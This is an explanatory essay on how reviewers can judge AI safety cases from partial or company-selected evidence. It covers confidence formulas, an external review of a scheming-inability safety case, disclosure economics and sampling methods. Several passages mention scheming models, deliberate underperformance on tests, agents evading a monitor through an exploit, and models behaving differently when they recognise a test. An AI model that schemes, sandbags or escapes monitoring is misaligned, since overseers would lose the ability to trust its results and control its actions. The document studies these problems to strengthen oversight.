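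The bound also shows that a reviewer's time does the most good when spent on the weakest claim. Suppose nine claims are each at 99% and one is at 70%, so the guarantee is 61%. Proving four of the strong claims beyond doubt would raise the guarantee to only 65%, while raising the weak claim to 99% would bring it to 90%. Management may prefer to show the reviewer the strong claims, since the evidence for them is in better order.

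### Claims and defeaters in Assurance 2.0

The sum of doubts comes from Assurance 2.0, a wider method for building and judging safety cases, developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) sets a standard called indefeasible justification, which requires the developer to have considered and answered all reasonable objections so thoroughly that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision.

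An Assurance 2.0 case is a tree, with the conclusion at the top, claims below it and evidence at the bottom. A step in the argument can also have a "sideclaim", a condition that must hold for the step to work. In the monitoring case, the sideclaim would be that the three claims cover every way a serious unauthorised action could escape notice. Writing the sideclaim down means that somebody has to defend it and a reviewer can challenge it.

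A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the argument, such as "agents can leave programs running after a session ends". The developer or reviewer investigates each one, and if they confirm it, the developer has to change the system or the safety case. Until the defeater is refuted or fixed, the claim it affects and every claim above it, including the conclusion, count as unsupported. This is true even if the defeater is in a minor branch and there is good evidence elsewhere.

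Some doubts never go away. A system may tolerate two failed sensors, for example, and three could fail at once. Such a residual doubt can stay in the case if the developer assesses how likely and how serious the consequences are, and someone consciously accepts the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, sort residual doubts as follows:

- **Significant:** one such doubt on its own is too risky, so the developer must treat it as a defeater and remove or reduce it.
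- **Minor:** one is acceptable, but many together might not be. Ten warnings that a person had to judge by eye may be tolerable, and a hundred may not.
- **Manageable:** a group of minor doubts that is small enough, and mild enough in total, to accept.
- **Negligible:** even a large number would not matter.

In the monitoring case, one urgent alert without a recorded response time would raise a minor doubt. If 150 of the 1,500 alerts had no recorded response time, the company could no longer claim that engineers answer them within 30 minutes.

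Under this method, Bloomfield and Rushby expect outside evaluators to understand why the system should have the properties claimed for it, follow the whole argument, and make "deep dives" into areas of particular interest. The evaluators should finish with a written statement of their understanding, assessment and decision. They do not have to repeat the developer's work. They can examine just part of the evidence, provided they read the whole argument, and on the assumption that the developers have explored everything themselves.

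This is difficult to apply to AI. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that the reasons a system is safe must come from its design. Engineers can explain, for example, why an aircraft has three sensors. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be impossible to find equivalent reasons in machine-learning systems, because they lack the structure that would supply them. Much of the evidence for AI models consists of tests instead.

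*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers who write a safety case for their own system are likely to overlook evidence against it because they want to reach a particular answer. The paper recommends three rounds of searching for defeaters, by the people who wrote the case, by colleagues who did not work on it, and by outsiders. The outsiders should try to find flaws, as a prosecutor would. In the paper's example, external reviewers of a missile defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

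### Numbers for an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues also tried the calculations on part of a published template for a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim there is that if AI makes a new type of attack possible, the developer will detect it and take the model offline within seven days. For this to hold, monitoring must detect the attack within a day, staff must update the safety case within five days, and the company must take the model offline within one more day. Counting the sideclaims, this small fragment has seven components that need a probability.

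For illustration, they assumed 60%, 90% and 80% for how well the evidence supported the three steps, and gave the sideclaims figures of their own. Multiplication put confidence in the seven-day claim at about 20%. The sum of doubts came out below zero, so it guaranteed nothing. To reach 95% for the fragment, every component would have to be at about 99.3% by either method. They expect such figures to be extremely hard to achieve, and the fragment is only a small part of a full safety case. (They describe the sum of doubts as exact for independent claims. It is exact only when no two claims can be false together, though at 99.3% the difference is tiny.)

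The paper tests a version of the Delphi method as a way to get the individual probabilities. In this method, experts give estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. The paper used language models as the experts and had them estimate the chance that each of eight defeaters to the cyber template would turn out to be justified. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, including the one for the worry that serious attacks may stay undisclosed. The eighth, for the worry that models might scheme to get around the training used to test them, was 19%. Ten runs gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of four to seven percentage points. The estimates are therefore repeatable, but they could still be wrong, because all ten runs could contain the same error.

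The team also ran into a problem that affects many AI safety cases. The template uses monitoring after release to deal with attacks that nobody can yet describe. If some doubt remains about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires an assessment of the resulting risk, but the likelihood and severity of such attacks are hard to estimate. The team suggests relying more on resilience, so that the case depends less on foreseeing each attack.

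### Should anyone put a number on confidence?

Bloomfield and Rushby have themselves become more cautious. Both calculations give lower figures the more claims a case contains, so a developer that breaks its argument into many small, well-supported steps gets a worse score than one that makes a single vague claim. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending either calculation for general use. They now choose a formula according to how the claims relate to one another, and the choice matters enormously. For three claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

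| Relationship between the three claims | Formula | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary; dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| Each is an independent route to the same conclusion | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

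A company could therefore report an overall figure anywhere from 55% to 99.7% without changing its view of any claim. A director who receives such a figure should ask which formula produced it and why the claims fit that formula. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, multiplication is still right for the cyber fragment because each step depends on the success of the one before.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, whose objections the 2025 report discusses at length, examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one type of example, a conclusion depends on 20 claims, 19 strong and one very weak, yet methods that average the claims still give high confidence. In another, a 95% claim and a 50% claim average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims of 95% each raises the average to about 91% without adding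 any evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they calculate confidence only after establishing that the argument is sound, and that a very weak claim would already have failed by then. They also call the splitting example contrived, because confidence in each piece of a test should be lower than confidence in the whole. Their first reply is convincing if somebody has properly examined every claim. A reviewer who has seen only part of the case can't assume that. Averaging could hide a weak claim that she had no chance to examine, so summing the doubts is safer for her, although it is pessimistic.

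Precise figures can also silence people who have good reasons to worry but no figures of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers doubted that its rubber seals would work in the cold, while managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were far too low. But words can mislead too. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials disagreed about what a "fair chance" of success meant, with serious consequences.

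Numbers seem most useful for comparing claims and deciding what to check next. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by how much each could reduce confidence, whether it would break the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much work it would take to settle. A reviewer can do this with rough figures, but would find it much harder to defend a claim that a company's safety case is, say, 93% likely to be right.

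### Outsiders review a Google DeepMind safety case

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a real example. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts:

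1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and "situational awareness", an understanding of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, according to tests.

Six people spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and was able to comment on a draft. Otherwise, the reviewers worked from public documents. They first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they would not influence one another. Together, these notes contained many of the problems that the later work confirmed. The reviewers then analysed the scope, built their own model of the system, worked out how it could cause harm and weighed the evidence. Two of them went through the argument element by element, each taking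 one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case was not good enough.

Much of what they needed was missing. The safety case did not define severe harm, so they set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. They had no description of the complete system and could not tell whether "the model" included its tools, memory and safeguards. They also had no hazard log, no target for acceptable risk and no assessment of the remaining risks. Some of these documents may exist inside Google, but the company had not published them with the paper.

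The safety case's scope worried the reviewers most. Its main claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if misaligned, but the text mostly discussed harm through scheming. It was unclear whether the case covered people deliberately misusing a scheming model, or ordinary mistakes. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, who run services such as Search and Android. Google DeepMind also expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. During that time, the company would be trying to improve its models' planning and awareness of context, because these make a model more useful. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on a release or whether it was research.

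The reviewers also challenged the first part of the argument with historical examples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of ordinary controls. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and neither incident was deliberate, so these examples don't show how easily a model could sabotage a company on purpose. But the CrowdStrike crash shows that a single change can cause severe harm under normal oversight, which casts doubt on the claim that extraordinary stealth is always necessary.

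For the second part, the reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities in those tests, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use, which is what the safety case needed to show. A model might recognise its situation and not act on it, or deliberately perform badly, and more runs of the same tests would not settle whether it had.

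The reviewers did not try to calculate confidence in the conclusion because they had found too many unresolved defeaters. They said the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument. They also believe the exercise shows the value of external review and Assurance 2.0, but this view needs some caution because one of them, Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0. Their specific criticisms are easier to trust, since readers can check them against the published safety case.

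The reviewers' recommendations would help any board that commissions a similar review. They want the developer to provide:

- the decision that the safety case supports, the exact version of the system, and who will use it and for what;
- the complete argument, with its assumptions, its known defeaters and the parts the developer considers weakest;
- a log of hazards, the developer's analysis of how harm could occur, and the risks it has chosen to accept;
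- full details of the tests, including how it set the pass marks and whether it tried to stop models from underperforming on purpose;
- examples of logs, monitor outputs, failures and near misses;
- the date or event after which the case no longer applies.

They would also have reviewers form their own view of the hazards and weak points before reading the developer's, and compare the two. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early for its missing parts and asked for those before spending months on the rest. Checking test results in detail is a poor use of time if the reviewer does not yet know which system the results describe.

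### How Britain's nuclear regulator chooses what to read

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Britain, has long had to judge safety cases too large to read in full. The legal starting point in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* is that the operator must produce an adequate safety case and identify the conditions and limits needed for safety. ONR uses "safety case" to mean both all of the operator's safety documentation and any part of it that the operator submits.

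ONR's inspectors choose which parts of a safety case to examine in depth, concentrating on those where a mistake would have the worst consequences, the design is new or complex, or the safety margin is thin. A specialist, for instance in the strength of pressure vessels, then traces a claim through the argument to the calculations and test records that support it. She looks for errors in that part and for signs of a general weakness, such as unchecked calculations or unrecorded assumptions.

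Because the sample is not random, ONR can't use it to calculate an error rate for the unread parts, but it can infer how well the operator produces safety cases. If the hardest parts are sound, and the same organisation wrote and checked the rest in the same way, there is reason to expect the rest to be sound too. If an inspector finds a weakness, she can examine more of the case and require the operator to check for the same problem elsewhere. The operator remains responsible for the whole safety case, including the parts ONR did not read.

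This inference is reasonable in an industry where operators' own independent assessors review a case before the regulator does. It is weaker for an AI developer that wrote its first safety case last year. The method can also miss a serious flaw in a part that everyone considers routine. In the monitoring case, an inspector would probably examine the monitor closely because it is the most complex component, but might pay little attention to the inventory of machines.

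### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had probably ignited on a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case, completed only the year before, should have identified this danger but had not dealt with it.

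The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE listed the hazards and was supposed to assess each one. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left about 40% of them "open" and about 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. But at a 2004 meeting to accept the work, BAE presented the task as complete and did not tell the project team how much remained.

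QinetiQ endorsed the safety case although, according to the review, it had not read BAE's reports or otherwise checked the work, and had sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting. QinetiQ did not qualify its endorsement to show that it had checked almost nothing, so officials who knew only that an independent adviser had approved the case would have overestimated how much assurance they had.

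The ministry's project team had not read the reports carefully either. It later worked through the remaining hazards itself and classed the fire risk from the hot pipe as "tolerable", for reasons Haddon-Cave considered plainly inadequate. He traced the failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. People who believed this saw the safety case as paperwork to finish and had little reason to search it for a danger that might ground the aircraft.

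Each of the three organisations could also assume that another had done the checking. An ONR-style examination of a few difficult areas might have found the hot pipe if an inspector had happened to choose that part of the aircraft. Anyone who read BAE's own reports could have counted the open hazards without any expertise.

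## What if the company chooses what the reviewer sees?

British nuclear inspectors choose which parts of a safety case to trace back to the test records. Reviewers of AI developers often have to work with the systems, tests and documents that the company chooses to give them. Even if every item is genuine and the reviewers read each one correctly, the company's selection can lead them to a badly wrong conclusion.

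Suppose a company has run ten test suites on a model and its safeguards. Each suite independently comes out clean with probability 0.95 if the system is safe and 0.5 if it is unsafe. The reviewer has time to examine three suites, and all three are clean.

If she drew the three at random, a safe system would give this result about 86% of the time (0.95³), and an unsafe one 12.5% of the time (0.5³). The result is therefore about 7 times as likely if the system is safe. A board that had thought the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe should now be about 87% confident that it is safe.

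Now suppose the company picked the three suites after seeing all ten results. It can supply three clean suites whenever at least three of the ten are clean, which is practically always the case for a safe system but also happens about 95% of the time for an unsafe one. Three clean suites are therefore only 1.06 times as likely to come from a safe system as from an unsafe one, and the board's confidence that the system is safe should rise from 50% to 51%.

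| Clean suites the reviewer sees | Odds for safety if she drew them at random | Odds for safety if the company picked them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 to 1 | 1.06 to 1 |
| 5 | 25 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 7 | 89 to 1 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 8 | 170 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| 10 | 613 to 1 | 613 to 1 |

The company would have to show seven or eight clean suites of its own choosing to provide as much evidence as three chosen at random. Its choice weakens the evidence because it already knows the results. If it had named the three suites before running any of them, the odds would be 7 to 1 again.

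If a board mistakes the company's picks for a random draw and approves every system that shows three clean suites, it will approve about 95% of unsafe systems, compared with 12.5% under a random draw. The only benefit is that it will also approve the 14% of safe systems that would have failed a random check.

### When silence is bad news

So far the company has had to show exactly three suites. Suppose instead that it can show as many as it likes, that everyone knows there are ten, and that it can't forge a result. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) and a paper by the economist Sanford Grossman from the same year explain why a company in this position ends up revealing everything.

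A company with ten clean suites will show all ten, because this sets it apart from every company with a worse record. If the board sees fewer than ten, it knows that at least one suite failed. A company with nine clean suites then has reason to show all nine, since the board would otherwise assume that it had eight or fewer. The same reasoning applies to every smaller number of clean suites, so the board can treat any suite it doesn't see as a failure.

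On this reasoning, three clean suites mean that the other seven failed. An unsafe system has exactly three clean suites about 12% of the time, and a safe one less than once in ten million. The same three genuine results can therefore be good evidence of safety, almost no evidence, or overwhelming evidence of danger, depending on how they were chosen.

However, companies often do keep quiet. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose disclosure would move the share price without affecting the business itself. His explanation was that investors often can't tell whether a manager has any such information, so a manager who withholds bad news can pass for one with nothing to report.

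For example, a board may not know whether the company has ever tested if agents can evade its monitor. Suppose such a test would come out clean with the same probabilities as the suites, and that the company would announce a clean result and say nothing about a failed one. The board starts at 50% confidence that the system is safe and then hears nothing:

| Chance, in the board's view, that the company ran the test | Confidence in safety after silence |
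|---|---|
| 100% | 9% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 10% | 49% |

When a company doesn't report a test's result, the omission is strong evidence of failure if the board knows that the test took place, but very little evidence if the board thinks the test unlikely. If the engineers in the monitoring case left out earlier versions of their test, a board that has never heard of those versions can't conclude anything from the omission.

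### Refused requests and redactions

When a company refuses a request, the reviewer usually learns that the document exists, so the uncertainty Dye described mostly disappears. But the company may be refusing to protect a trade secret, even one that would strengthen the safety case. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* deals with this kind of information, which would reduce a firm's future cash flows if disclosed.

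A company's refusal to share a document is stronger evidence that the document would damage the safety case if the company rarely refuses harmless requests. Suppose 10% of the documents a reviewer asks for would damage the safety case, and the company withholds all of them. If it also withholds 5% of the harmless ones, a withheld document has a 69% chance of being damaging. If it withholds 30% of the harmless ones, the chance is only 27%.

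Broad grounds for withholding documents help a company in two ways, even if it applies them honestly. The company can withhold more, and each refusal looks less suspicious. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are an example.

A company can also restore Dye's uncertainty about whether a document exists by declining to say, as its lawyers might if asked about a privileged investigation. And if the reviewer doesn't think to ask for something, she has no refusal to interpret.

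Redactions work much the same way. If the company marks each redaction, as Anthropic did in its pilot sabotage report, readers can at least ask what kind of material is missing and why. They can't draw conclusions from unmarked gaps like those in METR's Frontier Risk Report. When a trusted reviewer has read the hidden passage and can report whether it matters, the board has much less need to guess at the company's motives.

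### The best of a known number

Selection doesn't always make evidence worse. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees random results with one who sees the same number of results, but the highest from a larger set. The second evaluator knows how large that set was and takes the selection into account. Whether she is better or worse off than the first depends on how the errors in the results are distributed.

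Suppose a test measures the monitor's quality with a random, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2 points. The company runs the test ten times and shows only the highest score, which is on average 3.1 points too high. A reviewer who knows there were ten runs can subtract 3.1. The highest of ten scores varies less than a single score, so the remaining error has a standard deviation of only 1.2 points, and she learns more than she would from one run chosen at random.

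She would learn less if, for example, the errors followed an exponential distribution, where most are small but a few are large, and the large ones flattered the monitor. The best of ten runs may then be a freak result. Even after she corrects for the average exaggeration, the standard deviation is about 2.5 points, compared with 2 for a single random run. Di Tillio and colleagues show that, in general, the effect of selection depends on how often very large flattering errors occur, so selection helps when the distribution's upper tail is thin and does harm when it is thick.

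The reviewer also needs to know how many runs there were to make the correction. With normal errors, she should subtract 1.1 points from the best of two runs but 5 points from the best of 100. According to Di Tillio and colleagues, slight uncertainty about the number does little harm, but greater uncertainty tends to leave the evaluator worse off. The 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* adds that even then, selected results can sometimes be better than random ones.

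How the company selects results also matters. Instead of declaring ten runs and showing the best, it might rerun the test until a score clears the pass mark and show only that score. If errors are normally distributed, the reviewer learns less from this than from a single random run, even if she knows the pass mark. Engineers who fix a test and try again until it passes may see nothing wrong with this, but it is worse than openly picking the best of ten.

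These results provide little reassurance in the ten-suite example. They apply to scores on a continuous scale, but each suite is either clean or not, and the best three of ten are nearly always clean whatever the system is like. The theory also applies only if all the results measure one underlying quality, and real test suites examine different things. If the company leaves out the suite that tests the only way an agent could do serious harm, no adjustment to the other nine scores will reveal the problem.

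### One check, chosen partly by chance

A reviewer who can check only one thing might hope that the threat of a check keeps the company honest about everything else. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) shows when this is possible.

In the main example, an IT firm interviews a programmer who wants to appear as skilled as possible in mathematics and coding combined. The firm can test only one of the two skills, so it asks him for the ratio of his mathematics score to his coding score and uses the answer to set the probability of each test. Suppose he would score 60 in mathematics and 20 in coding (these scores are invented). If he truthfully reports three to one, the firm has a 75% chance of testing mathematics and a 25% chance of testing coding. Whichever it tests, it can work out the other score and the total of 80.

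If the candidate claims to be equally good at mathematics and coding, the firm tosses a coin to decide which to test, then doubles his score. He would score 60 in mathematics or 20 in coding, so the firm credits him with either 120 or 40. On average he still gets 80, so he gains nothing by lying. The firm learns both skills from one test. But it needs the candidate's own claim to set the odds, and choosing the test uniformly at random would not generally have the same effect.

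The method works because the candidate's strengths add up. It can also work when one strength partly replaces another. For instance, if either of two safeguards is sufficient alone, the reviewer need only check the one the company says is stronger. Carroll and Egorov show that the method fails when strengths are worth much more together than separately, particularly when the outcome depends on the weakest one.

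Most safety cases are weakest-link cases, because every necessary claim has to be true. Suppose a company has two necessary claims, one true and one false. If it admits the problem, it gets no approval. If it asserts both claims, it gets approval unless the reviewer checks the false one, so asserting both can't leave it worse off. To deter this company, the reviewer would have to check that claim every time. But another company's false claim might be the other one, so to deter both companies she would always have to check both claims, and she can check only one. In the monitoring case, a company with one false claim out of three would pass a single random check two times in three.

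A large enough penalty could change this. If the loss from exposure is more than twice the gain from approval, the company no longer benefits from the gamble with three claims. Carroll and Egorov leave out penalties because the receiver in their model has no control over what the sender gains or loses. A real board can dismiss a manager who misled it, but it can't as easily penalize the whole company.

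The theory also rests on assumptions that reviews of AI developers violate:

- **The check is exact.** A reviewer who examines a false claim may fail to notice that it is false.
- **The reviewer commits to a rule and decides what to check after hearing the claims.** Companies usually agree the scope beforehand, so they know which claims nobody will check.
- **The company knows the truth about itself.** The authors of the monitoring case may sincerely believe that the logs are complete. Incentives can stop them from lying but can't make them report a gap they haven't found.

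### What happened to the antidepressant trials

Researchers can rarely measure how much selection distorts a body of evidence, because they need the complete set for comparison. In medicine, a complete set exists for certain drugs, because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them. Researchers can therefore compare the trials that doctors read about in journals with all the trials that took place.

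*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared journal reports with FDA reviews for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that, in the researchers' opinion, made them look positive. Only three were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's. A doctor who read every published report would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The published reports also overstated the drugs' effectiveness by 32% overall and by between 11% and 69% for individual drugs.

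A closer reading of the published trials might not have exposed this. Statisticians often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its precision. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the plot tends to be asymmetric. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* reports that plots of the published trials showed no asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, yet the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 67% for bupropion. A reviewer who checks whether the material she received looks balanced may likewise be reassured even though evidence is missing.

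Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants and found that journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs. The journals still exaggerated the drugs' true effect by about a fifth, half as much as before. In the meantime, journals had begun to require companies to register trials, and a 2007 law had made companies report results. These rules may well have helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and large trials may be harder to leave unpublished.

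The trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, closely resemble the ten-suite example. Its maker had run seven, two positive and five negative, and only the positive ones appeared in journals. The FDA had all seven when it approved the drug, so full evidence doesn't necessarily reverse a decision. But a doctor who relied on the journals didn't know about the five failures.

The bias varies in strength. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same comparison for schizophrenia drugs and found mixed evidence. Four of the 24 trials were unpublished, all with unfavourable results, but the published trials exaggerated the drugs' effect only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. The antidepressant figures therefore show how large the distortion can become in a field with professional reviewers and strict regulation, but a board can't use them as a correction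 factor for an AI developer's tests.

### Selection without bad intent

The 2008 study could not determine who was responsible for the missing trials. Drug companies and researchers may not have submitted them, journals may have rejected them, or both may have happened. The bias need not have been planned, since an editor who prefers striking findings to dull ones adds to it without meaning to deceive anyone.

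Selection at an AI developer can be just as innocent. A reviewer asks to see a few systems that run agents, and a helpful manager suggests the ones with the best documentation because they are the quickest to understand. These systems probably belong to established teams that also configure their logging properly. Nobody suggests the machine that a researcher set up over a weekend, because it has no documentation, but it is also the one most likely to be missing from the logs.

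Suppose five of the ten suites are well documented and five are not. In a safe system, each suite still comes out clean 95% of the time. In an unsafe one, the well-documented suites come out clean 90% of the time and the neglected ones only 10%, so the average is still 50%. The rates differ because engineers use the well-documented suites constantly and fix the problems they find. If the company shares three well-documented suites without looking at the results, and all three are clean, those results favour safety by only about 1.2 to 1. That is nearly as weak as the evidence from a company that deliberately picked its best results. Three clean suites drawn at random from all ten would favour safety by almost 9 to 1.

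Innocent selection is in some ways harder to deal with. A reviewer can infer bad news from silence only if the company knows what it is holding back and why. If a manager forgot about the weekend machine, the reviewer can't infer anything about it from the manager's behaviour. Asking the staff whether they hid anything won't help either, because they will truthfully say no.

The way a company searches for evidence can also limit what the reviewer sees. OpenAI's first search on behalf of the Hugging Face investigators was for signs of the intrusion, so it was likely to miss agents that had left no obvious signs, even if everyone involved wanted the investigators to have a full picture.

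Evidence chosen for convenience can also make a company look worse than it is. Systems that have had an incident are often the best documented, because engineers investigated them afterwards. A reviewer who receives mostly files on those systems may overestimate how often things go wrong. To judge the direction of the bias, she needs to know how the material was chosen, not just what it contains.

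## How can a partial review be designed to inform about the whole?

A reviewer can only correct for how her evidence was selected if she knows the method. The simplest way to ensure this is to agree on the method with the company before either knows what the review will find. Auditors, election officials and software engineers have developed techniques for this, and for estimating how much a review has missed.

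### An index fixed before the draw

To draw a random sample, the reviewer needs a complete list. In the monitoring case this would be an index of all 400,000 sessions, with the date, the machine and the agent's permissions for each. The company has to finish the index before she draws the sample. Otherwise it could remove an embarrassing session after learning that she had picked it.

A cryptographic hash reveals later changes. A hash function is a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given string. The company and the reviewer could use one as follows:

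1. When a session ends, the company's software computes the hash of its log and adds it to the index.
2. At the end of each day, the company computes a hash of the whole index and sends that string to the reviewer.
3. After the last string arrives, the two sides generate the random numbers that select the sample, using a method neither can control. Election officials often roll ten-sided dice in public.
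4. The reviewer recomputes the hash of the index and of every log she opens, and compares them with the strings she already holds.

If anyone edits a log after the company has sent that day's string, the hashes will no longer match. Sending a string every day leaves staff much less time to alter the logs beforehand than sending a single string at the end of the quarter. The company can also hash sessions that it won't show the reviewer, such as the 30,000 its security team ran. She can't read them, but she knows how many there are. If a court or another reviewer gets access later, they can confirm that nobody has altered the sessions since they were hashed.

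The computing costs little. Agreeing on what counts as a session and getting every team to log sessions the same way take more work.

However, a hash can't reveal records that were already missing when the company computed it. An index that omits a session still has a valid hash, and an incomplete log will still match its hash later. In the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring, METR and Redwood found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If an exploit like that also kept actions out of the logs, the hashes would not reveal it.

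To test whether the index is complete, the reviewer needs a second record kept for a different purpose. A cloud provider's bills list the computing time the company used, and the company's login system may record every time an agent receives credentials. She samples items from this second record and looks for each one in the index. The Hugging Face investigators did something similar when they traced 100 messages back to the agents' transcripts. If the reviewer samples 300 agent launches at random and finds all of them in the index, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the launches in the second record are missing from the index.

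She can't say anything about launches that are missing from both the login system and the session logs. A researcher who runs a downloaded model on a workstation, for instance, may leave no trace in either. Records that an outsider keeps are less likely to have the same gaps as the company's own, but they tend to contain less detail. For example, a bill shows that a machine was running but not what an agent did on it.

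### Planted flaws

To estimate how many genuine flaws a reviewer misses in a set of records, someone else can plant flaws of the same kinds beforehand without telling her where they are. Suppose she finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, a detection rate of 70%, along with 21 genuine ones. If the genuine flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones, she has found about 70% of them too. The records therefore contained about 21 ÷ 0.7 = 30 genuine flaws, of which she missed about nine.

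Planting 20 flaws gives only a rough estimate of how many genuine flaws there are. If the reviewer finds 14 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for her detection rate is 46% to 88%, so the total number of genuine flaws could be between 24 and 46. If she found 140 of 200, the range would narrow to between 28 and 33. Neither range accounts for chance in how many of the genuine flaws she found.

Realistic planted flaws take time and expertise to write. The company's managers are a poor choice for this work because they have an incentive to make the flaws easy to find. Whoever writes the flaws should work on copies of the records and keep a sealed list of the changes, so that nobody mistakes a planted flaw for a real one after the review.

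People can only plant flaws they can imagine, so the detection rate for planted flaws may overstate how often a review catches the flaws that matter most. Redwood Research raises a similar problem with tests for misalignment. Developers can check such a test by training a similar model to misbehave and seeing whether the test catches it. Redwood argues that these exercises don't yet strongly support the claim that a test would catch a real misaligned model. METR raised a related objection that the planted flaws in Anthropic's experiments were too obvious.

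Planted flaws may also look artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that models get better at spotting synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed for a test as they improve. An AI model that reads the logs for the reviewer might flag planted sessions partly because they look staged, and would then do worse on genuine ones. Artificial cases can also make a model's behavior look worse than it is. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

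Still, an imperfect measurement of the detection rate is better than none, especially when an AI model reviews the logs. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that the tools evaluators use to inspect agents' records are not foolproof and need evaluation themselves. If someone mixes 100 planted sessions into the logs and the model catches 20, the reviewer at least knows not to assume that the sessions it didn't flag are free of problems.

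### Two independent teams

The reviewer can also estimate how much she missed without planting anything, using a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose two teams separately search the monitoring case for ways a serious unauthorised action could go unnoticed. Team A finds 12 flaws, Team B finds 10, and six are on both lists. Team A therefore found six of the ten flaws Team B found, or 60%. If Team A also found 60% of all the flaws, the total is 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain unfound.

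This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the same obvious flaws and miss the same subtle ones, and the large overlap makes them look more thorough than they were. Suppose there are 40 flaws, 20 easy to find and 20 hard, and each team has an 80% chance of finding each easy one and a 20% chance of finding each hard one. Each team will find about 20 flaws, with 13 or 14 in common, and the formula will give a total of about 29.

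Software engineers have used this method since 1992, according to *Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections after 10 Years Research*. Several inspectors read the same code or design document, and the overlap between the defects they list indicates how many remain undetected. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* (1997) compared several versions of the method and found that none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, which is discouraging for a review with only two teams. The versions also substantially underestimated the number of defects.

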